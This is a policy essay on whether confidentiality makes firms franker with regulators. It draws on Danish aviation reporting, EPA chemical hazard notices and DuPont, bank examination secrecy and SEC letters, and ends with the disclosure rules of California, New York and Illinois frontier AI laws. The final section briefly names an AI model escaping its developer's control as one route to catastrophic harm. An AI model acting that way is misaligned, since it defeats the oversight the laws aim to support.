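Most of the Danish evidence concerns people reporting events in which they took part, so it is a doubtful guide to what companies write about their products. The bill in Folketingstidende, the Danish parliament's official record, applied the reporting duty to businesses and aircraft owners as well as individuals, and by 2009 the rules required certain companies to run their own reporting systems. But the published counts sort reports by type of event rather than by who filed them, so they can't show whether airlines became more candid about their own failings.

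Anonymity also works better for a pilot than for a manufacturer. The regulator can remove a pilot's name and still warn other pilots about a confusing runway. If it removes the maker and model from a report about a surgical stapler, surgeons can't tell which stapler to avoid. In an industry with two major manufacturers, even a vague description might identify the company.

The Danish system also excludes events that ended in an accident. It covers events such as two aircraft passing too close and landing safely, so its secrecy seldom keeps information from someone who has been hurt. Many device reports concern patients who have been hurt, and promising secrecy to the company can keep information from them. Doris Levering, whose husband suffered brain damage after a stapler allegedly malfunctioned during liver surgery, asked why doctors could not see the true numbers. The manufacturer denied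 that the stapler was defective or had caused the injury.

Immunity would also do less to encourage candor in a manufacturer than in a pilot. Protection from prosecution and discipline removes most of a pilot's reason to hide an error, but a manufacturer that is safe from fines could still lose sales if surgeons learned that its stapler jams.

The Danish results may apply more directly to what employees tell their own employers. A company can't report a fault that a mechanic was too afraid to mention. Protecting the mechanic from punishment, as some laws now try to do for people who report dangers from AI, could help the company learn about more faults, even if its own report to the regulator is public. The company would still have to decide how much of what it learned to write down.

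## What did chemical companies file when their safety studies could be published?

Since 1977, American chemical companies have had to report newly discovered hazards to EPA in notices that the public can read. In 1991 the agency sharply cut the penalty for reporting late but made the notices no more confidential, and companies submitted thousands of old studies. The episode helps separate fear of punishment from fear of publicity, though imperfectly, because there are no confidential notices of the same kind to compare with the public ones.

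### Who decides that a risk is substantial?

Congress included a duty to report in the Toxic Substances Control Act partly because manufacturers had been slow to share bad news. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains how a company should judge whether a risk is substantial. The company should consider how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur, and it needs less evidence of exposure for more serious effects. Cancer or birth defects in laboratory animals can be enough on their own. The company should not wait for conclusive proof or weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk.

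EPA complained that some companies were convincing themselves that they didn't need to report. Suppose that rats given a new solvent develop more liver tumors than untreated rats. The company's toxicologist concludes that the risk isn't substantial because mice given the same solvent stayed healthy and nobody outside the laboratory has touched it. Even if the toxicologist was right, EPA's position was that the company should consider the tumors for immediate reporting without first using such arguments to discount them.

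Pesticide makers have less room to play down a bad result with this kind of reasoning, whether or not the public will read the report. Wagner and Michaels (2004), in *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science*, point out that the pesticide rules list many reportable effects, including minor ones, and also cover abandoned studies and experts' opinions. A company that doubts a result must report it and can attach its objections. For other chemicals, EPA has issued only guidance, which leaves the company to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

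Most substantial-risk notices contain standard toxicity studies. Companies rarely report accidents or unexpected illnesses. Wagner and Michaels attribute this to the lower chance of getting caught, since EPA could later find the records of a planned study much more easily than evidence of an illness that nobody wrote up. The cost of testing also affects who files. Nearly all notices come from large and medium-sized companies, which can afford toxicity tests, according to EPA's 2026 *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. The agency expects about 552 notices a year from 35 companies.

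### What the public can read

The act generally forbids EPA to release trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but makes an exception for health and safety studies. The exception applies if the chemical is on the market or if the act requires the company to test it or notify EPA about it. *TSCA Protects Confidential Chemical Identities In Health and Safety Studies From Disclosure* (Duvall and Franz, 2012) traces the exception to a dispute over pesticides, in which EPA argued that a company could not claim an entire study as a trade secret. Congress adopted that view. EPA still may not release data that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture's ingredients.

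The act does not say plainly whether the chemical's name is part of the study. In 2010 EPA announced that Congress had generally meant the public to know which chemicals companies had studied. Duvall, a lawyer, and Franz, an official of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, replied that a name can be a valuable trade secret and that a generic description would often be enough. Because of DuPont's confidentiality claims, EPA used such a description in its memorandum on the DuPont settlement, calling the chemicals in the three late rat studies only "perfluorinated." A worker who reads the memorandum can't tell whether any of them is in use at the plant. Duvall and Franz also warned that publishing names would discourage innovation and send jobs abroad, which is a separate objection from the claim that disclosure chills candor.

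Wagner and Michaels examined EPA's lists of substantial-risk notices from late August 2000 to October 27, 2003, and found that companies had concealed either the chemical's name or their own in about 20 to 25 percent of them. Confidentiality claims were far more common in notices of new chemicals, appearing in more than 90 percent of them according to a 1992 study by Hampshire Research Associates that Wagner and Michaels cite. The rates probably differed because companies had to justify secrecy in advance for a substantial-risk notice but not for a new chemical. Even so, when EPA had the resources to check the claims in substantial-risk filings, it found invalid ones in as many as half of the filings or more.

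These redactions kept information from the public but not from EPA, which receives the full text. They may protect candor, because a company that can black out a fact in the public copy has less reason to leave it out of the original. A nonprofit's 1990s review of more than 13,000 notices, also cited by Wagner and Michaels, is more worrying because it found that some contained too little information about the risk or the research method for a reader to judge the results. Fear of disclosure could explain this vagueness, but so could carelessness, and the review had no confidential notices for comparison.

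### The 1991 audit

By 1991 a company with an old, unreported study had a strong reason to leave it in the files. The maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day of delay, so a company that reported a study ten years late could in theory owe more than $91 million. Companies told EPA that the penalties discouraged them from searching their records. They also accused the agency of changing its interpretation of the law. EPA denied this but offered them a one-time deal.

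Under the agreement, a company that signed up by May 2, 1991 had to search its files and submit anything it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million. It also had to accept that every late study was a violation and give up its right to a hearing. In return, EPA would impose no further civil penalties for those studies. But EPA could still seek the full penalty if a company withheld a study it had wrongly judged not reportable. The agency also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not take part.

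The audit was supposed to end in October 1991, but some companies had so many records that EPA allowed extensions. To keep studies coming in, the agency warned that it would look unfavorably on extension requests from companies that had sent nothing by late November. By 1996, EPA had settled with 123 companies.

According to Wagner and Michaels, companies sent in 11,000 studies, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, which implies an earlier total of about 2,750. If the 123 companies that settled supplied all 11,000, they sent about 89 each on average. The 11,000 figure comes from a 1996 *National Law Journal* item rather than from EPA, but it is consistent with the nonprofit's review of more than 13,000 notices.

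Greater secrecy can't explain the surge. Companies could claim trade secrets, but they had to justify each claim and supply a second copy without the confidential parts, which EPA could publish without further notice. They still sent thousands of studies that outsiders might read once the penalties for confessing fell and the threat of enforcement rose. This is strong evidence that publicity alone does not keep most unfavorable studies from regulators.

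The terms encouraged companies to send anything doubtful, so it does not follow that they had been hiding 11,000 serious dangers. After 167 animal studies, a company had reached the $1 million limit and could submit the rest without paying more, while any study it withheld might still bring a full penalty.

The lower penalty also can't explain why companies failed to report the studies when they were new, since they would have paid no fine for reporting promptly. EPA thought some had misread the law and dismissed results they should have reported. Others may have expected nobody to check, or feared what regulators, customers or plaintiffs' lawyers would do with the results.

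### The study that might have cost DuPont $15,000

DuPont took part in the audit and settled with EPA in 1996, but it did not use the audit to report its 1981 blood data. If EPA had counted the data as one human study, reporting them would have added $15,000 to DuPont's penalty, or nothing if DuPont had already reached the limit on total penalties.

*Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005) set out what DuPont might have had to pay over the same data once EPA took the company to court.

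| Basis for the penalty | Amount for the 1981 blood data |
|---|---|
| One human study under the 1991 audit | $15,000 |
| Monthly penalties, 1981 to 2001 | $6,127,917 |
| Daily penalties, limited to the five years before the complaint | $16,582,500 |
| Daily penalties, 1981 to 2001 | $183,837,500 |

Nakayama, who ran EPA's enforcement office, doubted that the agency would get the largest sum. No administrative judge had ever imposed the maximum daily penalty for failing to file a substantial-risk notice, and DuPont could argue that the statute of limitations barred some or all of the claim. EPA settled all eight alleged violations for $10.25 million in penalties, plus $6.25 million that DuPont would spend on environmental projects. The penalties came to less than 6 percent of the theoretical maximum for the blood data alone.

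The fine for late reporting poorly explains why DuPont did not report the blood data during the audit, when it could have settled the matter for a small payment. DuPont had reason to fear that evidence of a worker passing the chemical to her fetus could alarm the public and help anyone suing the company. It may also have believed its own argument that the data only confirmed what animal tests had shown. The audit did not test that belief, because each company decided for itself which studies it had to report.

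Another violation, DuPont's failure to report blood results for twelve people who lived near the plant, is harder to attribute to fear of exposure. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with about 5 in the general population. The lawyer who had exposed the 1981 data sent EPA the results in September 2004, two months after the agency filed its first complaint against DuPont. Since the opposing lawyer already had the results, DuPont could gain little by keeping them from EPA. It seems likelier that the company read its duty to report narrowly.

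The audit also weakened EPA's case over contaminated drinking water near the plant. Over five years, EPA had issued so many notices, waivers and amendments about the audit that companies could dispute which kinds of contamination they still had to report. DuPont claimed EPA had waived enforcement altogether, and the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. EPA agreed to count only the period from 1992 to 1996, which reduced the penalty for the water data to about $1 million before other adjustments. Nakayama thought the agency might otherwise have recovered nothing.

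### Publicity, lawsuits or weak enforcement?

Weak enforcement best explains why so many ordinary studies stayed in company files. Wagner and Michaels put the usual penalty at roughly $5,000 to $15,000 for each unreported incident and found that EPA devoted fewer resources to enforcing its chemical and pesticide laws than to its other programs. A company that expects a small fine and a small chance of discovery has little reason to report unfavorable results, even if the report would stay confidential.

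A later case followed the same pattern as the earlier audit. After EPA filed a complaint against Hewlett-Packard in 1998, the company agreed to audit its other facilities, and its total liability for that audit was capped at $600,000. It then filed nine substantial-risk reports, although the public's right to read such reports had not changed. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

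Leniency doesn't always have this effect. In the 1990s several states passed laws that let companies keep their environmental audits confidential or excused them from penalties for violations they disclosed. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller 1999) reports a survey in which these laws made no difference to how much companies audited themselves or disclosed. This is modest evidence against the chill claim, since confidentiality should have encouraged franker audits. However, Stoner and Miller both worked for EPA, and a survey of companies can't reveal much about violations they never disclosed. In the federal cases, unlike these, EPA had already caught Hewlett-Packard and had threatened the whole industry in 1991. Leniency probably works better when companies think they would otherwise get caught.

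Fear of lawsuits and fear of publicity are harder to tell apart, since publication can prompt lawsuits. Both fears should matter most for findings like DuPont's blood data, which involve identifiable people and possible injuries. Such findings make up a tiny share of all studies, but a regulator needs them more than routine rat tests. The audit therefore shows that companies can file many reports despite publication, but DuPont's conduct leaves open the possibility that publication keeps them from filing the most damaging ones.

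EPA's failure to post new notices between 2019 and January 2022 offers only a limited test of whether publication affects candor, even though the notices became harder to find while the duty to file them stayed the same. The agency's running total, 25,222 notices by December 2025, doesn't show whether companies filed more of them during the lapse, and yearly counts would be hard to interpret because the pandemic disrupted laboratories in the same period. Comparing how much detail the same companies gave, and how often they claimed confidentiality, before, during and after the lapse would be more informative. Finding no change would still be weak evidence, because a company could expect EPA to post its notice eventually, as the agency did.

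### How accurate were public pollution reports?

The Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of chemical emissions, shows how much outside readers can miss. EPA discovered that many factories were not reporting their nitrate releases and offered them an audit with modest penalties. Nitrate reporting then rose from 60 to 98 percent, according to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*. Nearly 600 companies agreed to check more than 1,000 facilities, and their reports added 420 million pounds of nitrates and 106 million pounds of other chemicals to the register. The companies paid a little over $1.4 million in total, or roughly $2,400 each.

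Many of these companies may have made a mistake. Nitrates can form when a factory neutralizes acid in its wastewater, so a manager who never bought any might not realize that the plant had to report them. Whatever the cause, the omissions are a problem for the claim that public scrutiny disciplines companies. Environmental groups, journalists and neighbors could all read the register, yet a huge quantity of pollution was missing from it until the regulator investigated. Outsiders may have no reason to notice a factory that reports nothing, even if they can question a figure that seems too low.

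The figures companies do report can also be wrong, as de Marchi and Hamilton's comparison of the register with air monitor readings suggested. But a monitor measures pollution from every nearby source, including traffic and other factories, so its readings can more easily cast doubt on an industry's claimed reductions than prove that one plant's report was false.

Companies have falsified safety data for reasons that had little to do with public disclosure. Coal mine operators must send dust samples from their mines to a government laboratory and face a fine if the dust level is too high. In the 1990s the laboratory discovered that operators had tampered with hundreds of samples. According to Wagner and Michaels, suspicious samples came from about a third of the mines covered by the law, and more than 200 operators and some of their contractors were eventually convicted. Their immediate reason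 to cheat was the fine, which did not depend on whether anyone else saw the results. The laboratory caught them by examining the physical samples, which few readers of a written report could do.

### Studies that companies need not share

Chemical companies also argue that publication deprives EPA of studies it would like to see. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) make this case in an article on protecting the value of safety studies. A company may spend millions of dollars on its studies, and other companies that need the same data to sell the chemical in another country would normally have to pay for it. If EPA posts the full report online, the owner may lose that income.

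Companies often own safety studies jointly, especially studies they commissioned to meet European registration requirements. Their contracts commonly forbid any owner to give a study to a government unless the law requires it. Suppose EPA is evaluating a solvent and asks companies for information, and one owner has a relevant study it has no duty to submit. If EPA will publish whatever it receives, the owner must either break its contract or withhold the study. EPA could then issue a subpoena, write a rule or order new tests, but all of these take time, and new tests might repeat work companies have already done.

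The argument is plausible, but it concerns voluntary submissions, which American courts have long treated separately from compelled ones. The usual contract allows disclosures that the law requires, so it doesn't override a legal duty to report. The fear of losing income also applies as much to good results as to bad ones. A study that finds a solvent harmless may be worth more to a rival seeking permission to sell it than a study that finds tumors. So publication could discourage a company from volunteering reassuring evidence, which is a loss to the regulator but doesn't suggest that the company is hiding a hazard.

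Bergeson and colleagues propose ways to protect the data without keeping the findings secret. Under each option, EPA would receive the complete study. It could then publish a version without the details that rivals need, write its own summary, as it does for pesticides, or let people read the full report in a supervised room without copying it. Outside scientists would find it harder to check the analysis if they had only a summary.

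Companies can send EPA studies that they don't consider reportable, under the label "for your information". The agency expects only five such submissions a year. That fits the warning that publication discourages sharing, but it doesn't show a decline without comparable figures from earlier years. Companies also have a self-interested reason to use the label. Wagner and Michaels noted that it lets them give EPA a study without admitting that it reveals a substantial risk.

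In practice, whether a submission is voluntary or compulsory depends on the company's own judgment. If its toxicologists disagree about whether a study meets the threshold for compulsory reporting, a company that wants to protect the study's commercial value has a reason to side with those who think it doesn't. Publication could then reduce compulsory reporting too, and EPA would have no record that the company had considered reporting the study.

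## Are banks franker because supervision is secret?

Chemical companies must assume that outsiders may read their hazard notices, whereas American law keeps nearly everything that passes between a bank and its examiners from the public. Regulators defend this secrecy partly by saying that bankers would otherwise tell them less. The secrecy that makes banking seem a good test of this claim has also kept researchers away from the records, and no published study appears to have measured whether it makes banks tell examiners more. The closest studies examine what regulators wrote, or how depositors and investors reacted.

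### What examiners learn and who may know it

Banks file detailed quarterly accounts, most of which the public can read. Examiners go beyond these accounts in their reports, where they assess doubtful loans, describe particular borrowers' finances and judge the bank's managers. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year.

Examiners summarize their findings in a 1-to-5 rating called CAMELS, named after the six things they score: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also score the bank as a whole. According to the Philadelphia Fed (2014), a bank rated 3 or worse gets closer scrutiny, and one rated 4 or 5 may have to tighten its lending controls or raise capital. Only the bank's top management learns the rating.

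Some of these scores depend more on the bank's candor than others do. An outsider could estimate capital or earnings from the quarterly accounts. To score management, an examiner might need to learn from the bank's employees whether the risk officer's warnings ever reach the board.

The ratings, the examination reports and the letters about them are confidential supervisory information. Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* describes three legal supports for the secrecy. Examiners who disclose the information can face fines or prison, and a special exemption shields it from the Freedom of Information Act. The Federal Reserve also claims to own the information, even when a bank produced it and wants to publish it, so that releasing it amounts to stealing government property.

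Confidentiality protects what a bank tells its examiner more than the underlying facts. Under a rule proposed by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, a business plan on a bank's own computer would not be confidential supervisory information, but the copy the bank gave its examiner would be (OCC 2026). A bank that confides in its examiner therefore can't be sure the same facts won't come out some other way.

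### Frankness and bank runs

Regulators give two reasons for the secrecy, often without distinguishing them. George (2020), who was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City and had started there as an examiner, distinguished them in *Confidentially Speaking*. The first reason is that exposing some findings could endanger the bank. The second is that confidentiality helps examiners and managers trust each other enough to talk frankly.

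The main danger to the bank is a run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay all its depositors at once. If they read that examiners have doubts, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the bank may fail over a problem it could have fixed. This risk would justify some secrecy even if bankers told examiners everything they knew. The argument about frankness applies to companies in general, but the argument about runs applies to few industries besides banking, since a drug maker's customers, for example, can't all demand their money back at once.

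The two arguments are connected, because a bank that fears a run has a strong motive to hide bad news. The OCC combines them in its proposal. It adds that examiners would also hesitate to write down a harsh finding if they knew it might start a run. The agency cites its experience as a supervisor but offers no data on how much banks withhold.

An earlier official came closer to describing actual behavior. Hove (1999), in *Regulatory Burden Relief*, testified to a House subcommittee as vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks. He warned of a "chilling effect" on both banks and examiners if people suing banks could routinely obtain examination reports. Regulators had already received thousands of subpoenas for these reports and similar records.

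Hove also said that a growing number of banks had become reluctant to share confidential information. A federal court had recently held that a bank gives up its attorney-client privilege in a document by showing it to a regulator. Suppose a bank's lawyer writes a memo concluding that the bank has overcharged thousands of borrowers. If the bank gives the memo to an examiner, the borrowers' lawyers may be able to demand it too, so the bank is safest withholding it.

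Hove gave no figures, but he was reporting something that was happening, not predicting it. His report concerned lawsuits, not publication. The bill he supported would have let banks keep their privilege when they answered examiners' questions. Congress could adopt that remedy whether or not it published the ratings.

### When enforcement orders became public

Part of the secrecy ended in 1989. Since 1966, regulators had been able to issue formal orders requiring a troubled bank to take steps such as raising capital or improving its lending. They normally did so only after gentler methods had failed, and they kept the orders secret. In 1985, a year after the collapse of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, the FDIC proposed publishing them. Banks objected that this would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 letters to the agency supported the proposal, and it stalled. In August 1989, after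 hundreds of lenders had failed in the savings-and-loan crisis, Congress ordered regulators to publish their final orders, but examination reports and ratings stayed secret.

*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares regulators' behavior before and after the change. The old orders were hard to find. The FDIC and the National Archives did not supply them despite several Freedom of Information Act requests, according to an early draft of the paper, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019). But the 1989 law also made regulators announce when they lifted an order, even one issued in secret, and each announcement gave the bank's name and the order's original date. A commercial database contained 193 of these announcements.

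The method misses any order that regulators issued and lifted before the law took effect, which would make regulators look less active in the secret years than they were. Kleymenova and Tomy limited the problem by going back only four years, since banks usually took two to four years to satisfy an order. An order that began in 1985 and ended in 1988 would still be missing.

They found that once the public could see enforcement orders, regulators issued more of them, acted sooner and relied more on signals that outsiders could also observe, such as the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. Chicago Booth's summary of a 2020 version compares a bank where this share was higher than at three-quarters of its peers with a bank where it was lower than at three-quarters. The first bank was 1.48 times as likely as the second to receive an order before the law, and 1.75 times as likely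 afterward. The 2019 draft put these figures at 1.27 and 1.81, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

The crisis itself is the obvious rival explanation, because it gave regulators more bad banks to deal with and more reason to be strict. Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) tested for this in a later version of *Observing Enforcement* and reported that the results held. They also found that, compared with the secret period, regulators became 40 percent more likely to act in counties with many newspapers for their population, and acted 31 percent faster. A national crisis doesn't readily explain that difference, although counties with many newspapers may have differed in other ways too.

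Kleymenova and Tomy also compared the text of some secret orders from 1983 and 1984, which they collected at the National Archives, with that of public orders from 1989 to 1997. The public orders were 46 percent longer on average, contained more numbers and more boilerplate, and required another five and a half years of education to understand. Kleymenova and Tomy think regulators were protecting their own reputations.

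The regulator wrote these orders and the banks only had to obey them, so the added boilerplate is not evidence that banks became vaguer. It does suggest that officials write defensively for a public audience even when they have no product to sell, which makes it more plausible that companies would too. But the boilerplate may have other causes. Regulators were issuing more orders, and an office that issues many of them will probably start from a template. The oldest and newest orders are also up to fourteen years apart, long enough for legal drafting to change anyway.

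The finding about observable signals bears more directly on what banks told their examiners. Suppose a loan officer tells an examiner that the bank's biggest borrower has pledged the same building to two lenders, while the bank's published figures still look healthy. A regulator working in secret can issue an order based on that conversation, but one that must publish the order may wait until the loan goes bad and the figures support it. In that case the bank was frank and the regulator didn't use what it learned. The loan officer may instead have kept quiet because a confession could now lead to a public order. Either would make regulators appear to rely more on public figures, and Kleymenova and Tomy couldn't observe the conversations to tell which happened. As in the second explanation, a weak bank in Berlin's model hesitates to confess if investors can see how the supervisor responds.

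Banks did have reason to fear publication. In the 2019 draft, deposits at banks under an order fell by an estimated 3.2 to 7 percent relative to the secret period, with a large fall in uninsured deposits, which their owners can lose if the bank fails. According to Chicago Booth, banks that received public orders strengthened their capital slightly but were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks that had received secret ones, and they failed almost nine months earlier. Earlier failure may have saved the insurance fund money if those banks would have failed anyway, but publication may have caused the failure of some that could have recovered. Either way, a manager would have much the same reason to hold back from an examiner.

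Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, who studied disclosure at troubled banks during the same crisis, seem to disagree. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* quotes their conclusion that better disclosure "was not destabilizing" and helped the market discipline banks. Both findings can be true if depositors left the banks named in the orders without panicking about the rest, which would be bad for the named banks but reassuring about the banking system. Jordan and colleagues' conclusion also covers only disclosure's effects on markets, so it answers only the argument about runs. Banks might have told examiners less without any market reaction to reveal it.

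Neither study shows what would happen if regulators published the ratings. By the time a regulator issues a formal order, it has usually tried persuasion, and the bank has little goodwill left to lose. An examination, by contrast, may catch a problem while it is small and while fixing it still depends on the managers' cooperation.

### Telling a bank its own rating

Regulators used to keep some CAMELS ratings secret even from the banks they rated. When they decided in the 1990s to share them with the banks, critics predicted that supervision would suffer. Brookings reports that Feldman, Jagtiani and Schmidt examined the change and found no loss of effectiveness, and it treats the result as a reason to doubt similar warnings about publication.

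This reason is modest because the change showed the rating only to the bank, which can complain about a poor rating but has no wish to start a run on itself. The change tested part of what regulators worry about, whether examiners would still criticize managers who could see the rating, but not whether managers would still confide in examiners if depositors were going to see it.

### Letters from the securities regulator

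The best financial evidence for the discipline claim comes from outside banking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges. When something looks wrong or incomplete, its staff send a comment letter and the company replies, sometimes over several rounds. In 2004 the SEC announced that it would publish these reviews.

Duro, Heese and Ormazabal collected 11,215 reviews from 1998 to 2013, of which 3,292 had begun before the change and stayed private. To test whether publication mattered, IESE's *The supervision of listed companies* (2018) explains, they measured how strongly share prices reacted to earnings surprises on the days companies announced their quarterly results. When a company earns ten cents a share more than investors expected, for example, its share price should jump if they trust the figure, but will move less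 if they suspect creative accounting.

Prices reacted more strongly after the SEC began publishing the letters from its reviews. The increase was larger for companies with many institutional investors, such as pension funds, which are more likely to read the letters, and for reviews that raised more substantial questions. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal conclude in *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency* that the letters appear to be effective once they are public.

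This supports the idea that outside readers make companies report more carefully, though it measures what investors believed rather than whether the figures were right. Investors had other reasons to trust company accounts more after 2004, including the stricter accounting law Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The effect was larger at companies with attentive shareholders, which fits the explanation that publication mattered, but those shareholders might have noticed the other reforms too.

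The SEC's letters became shorter and covered fewer topics, even though the number of supervisors grew. IESE calls the policy almost costless, which overlooks the possibility that staff had stopped asking some awkward questions, though they may equally have dropped trivial ones. Bank regulators' orders grew longer when they were made public, while the SEC's letters shrank, so a document's length is a poor guide to its writer's candor.

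The earnings announcements were always public, but after the change investors could also see which parts the SEC had questioned. The study therefore shows little about how companies write to a regulator when they expect privacy. Their replies to the SEC would be a better test, because companies had to defend their own accounts in them and, after 2004, knew that investors might read them. A researcher could compare how fully companies answered similar questions before and after the change.

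### Central bankers on the record

One study did compare what people said before and after they learned that the public would read their words. It looked at the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve group that sets US interest rates. The committee had long recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes, but most members believed that no verbatim record survived. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

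Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to sort what members said by topic. They compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers, with more of a reputation to make, would respond more strongly to an audience. They found evidence of discipline, in that newcomers came better prepared, with more figures to support their view of the economy. They also found evidence of conformity, in that newcomers took less part in the back-and-forth when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates. A measure of how much members influenced what others said later suggested that the gain from discipline was larger than the loss from conformity.

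Members of a committee think aloud, and publicity may stop someone from trying out a half-formed objection. A company's safety filing has usually been through several drafts and a legal review, which remove most such objections whether or not the filing will be public. Any gain in preparation from publicity may carry over better to filings, since a company can always check its figures again. In banking, the closest parallel to a committee meeting is the conversation between an examiner and a loan officer, where a hesitant remark may be the first sign of trouble.

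The study also gives little evidence about immediate publication, because members knew that nobody outside would read their words for five years. An official seeking a second term and a bank trying to keep its depositors both have less to fear from publication in five years than from publication now.

### The argument since 2023

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after a run by depositors. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article that calls for publishing parts of the ratings treats the failure as evidence against secrecy. Supervisors had struggled with the bank for more than 18 months, but the public learned of its condition only when it collapsed. The article blames slow downgrades on examiners' fear of being wrong and of being challenged by the bank's managers or their own superiors. But it concedes that publishing the supervisors' assessments would probably not have saved the bank, because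 the assessments were inadequate.

Silicon Valley Bank also doesn't help the case for secrecy. Supervisors could work out its losses on bonds from figures it had already reported, so they didn't need the bank to disclose them in confidence. Secrecy may encourage a bank to speak frankly, but supervisors still have to act on what they know.

The same article responds to Prescott's warning that publication would lead banks to distort what they tell supervisors by proposing to publish anyway and raise the penalties for lying. However, as the earlier worked example showed, fines deter false figures better than they deter vague wording.

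It also points out that leaks have not caused runs. One leak in 2024 indicated that 11 of 22 large banks had a middling score of 3 for operational risk and governance. This is weak evidence, because depositors can't tell from a count which bank to leave.

For the very largest banks, secrecy may already be incomplete. Every quarter, the FDIC publishes the combined assets of all banks rated 4 or 5. When Brookings examined the figure, the total was $49 billion, and each of the ten largest banks had more than $300 billion. If the total rose to $400 billion, anyone with a list of banks by size could narrow the new addition to one or two banks. A small bank could be added without anyone noticing. The banks whose failure would do the most damage therefore have the least reason to rely on secrecy, and they still submit to examination.

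People who want more openness also disagree about whether it should depend on a bank's size. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC’s Hoenig Calls for Disclosure of Large Bank Exam Info* (2016) reports that Thomas Hoenig, then the FDIC's vice chairman, urged regulators to get large banks to disclose more supervisory information. George gave the idea qualified support, because large banks have investors who would read the findings and press for changes. A small bank may have few outside investors, and details of its loans could identify a local customer. The Brookings essay on supervisory secrecy is more radical. Its options include abolishing the category of confidential supervisory information, publishing redacted reports and final ratings, or releasing everything after a delay of some years.

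In 2026 regulators proposed the largest changes in decades to the secrecy rules. FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) and the OCC's proposal would let banks show confidential supervisory information to certain outsiders without asking permission each time, but neither would let depositors read a current rating. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) lists possible merger partners, service providers and people about to take senior jobs at the bank. Most of these outsiders would have to sign confidentiality agreements. The OCC would also allow sharing with nonprofit groups, including trade associations. Comments on both proposals closed on October 5.

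The OCC says the mention of criminal penalties in its existing rules has discouraged banks from sharing information even when they lawfully could, and it proposes to remove the reference. It also admits that banks negotiating mergers have had an incentive to evade the restrictions on sharing. A buyer wants to know what examiners found, and the seller may lose the deal by refusing to say. A banker therefore can't count on a conversation with an examiner staying private today, and would have even less reason to under the proposals.

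Regulators are also guarding the most sensitive material more closely. In July 2026 they said they would limit how much of it banks send them and how much they store, partly by reading it at the bank instead (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). They would also tell a bank within 72 hours if someone compromised its data. Holding less data protects banks that fear leaks, but it leaves regulators with fewer records to consult later.

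Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that banks have urged regulators to restrict rating downgrades more tightly and perhaps to stop rating management altogether. The management score depends more than any other on judgment and on what people inside the bank are willing to say. If regulators dropped it, they would have one less reason to seek such candor, even if examinations stayed secret.

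The proposals could also supply some of the missing evidence, because both would loosen the restrictions on records more than 25 years old. The OCC reasons that this is very unlikely to discourage frank discussion now, since most of the people involved will have left. Examination reports from both before and after the 1989 law are already old enough. A researcher could take the loans that troubled banks told examiners were sound and check what share later went bad. If banks began hiding problems once admitting them could lead to a published order, that share should have risen after 1989 by more than the crisis would explain. The files would have to still exist, though, and the Brookings essay says that some old supervisory records were deliberately destroyed.

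## What must AI developers publish, and what may regulators keep confidential?

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois make some safety information public, as with chemical hazard notices, and keep some confidential, as with bank examinations. Developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their tests, but they report to the state in confidence about serious incidents and the dangers of using their own models in-house. European Union law gives officials fuller reports and the public much less information. None of these laws explicitly states that companies would be less candid without confidentiality.

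California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first and has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with Senate Bill 315, the first state law to require outside audits (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). It also takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

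The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained one and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

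| Law | Published by the company | Released by the regulator | Kept from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety frameworks; transparency reports | Anonymized yearly reports on incidents and on employees' warnings, from 2027 | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use; employees' warnings |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety frameworks; transparency reports | List of registered large developers; anonymized yearly report on incidents, from 2028 | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use |
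| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety frameworks; transparency reports; redacted audit reports | List of registered large developers; anonymized yearly report on incidents, by 2029 | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use; employees' warnings; unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
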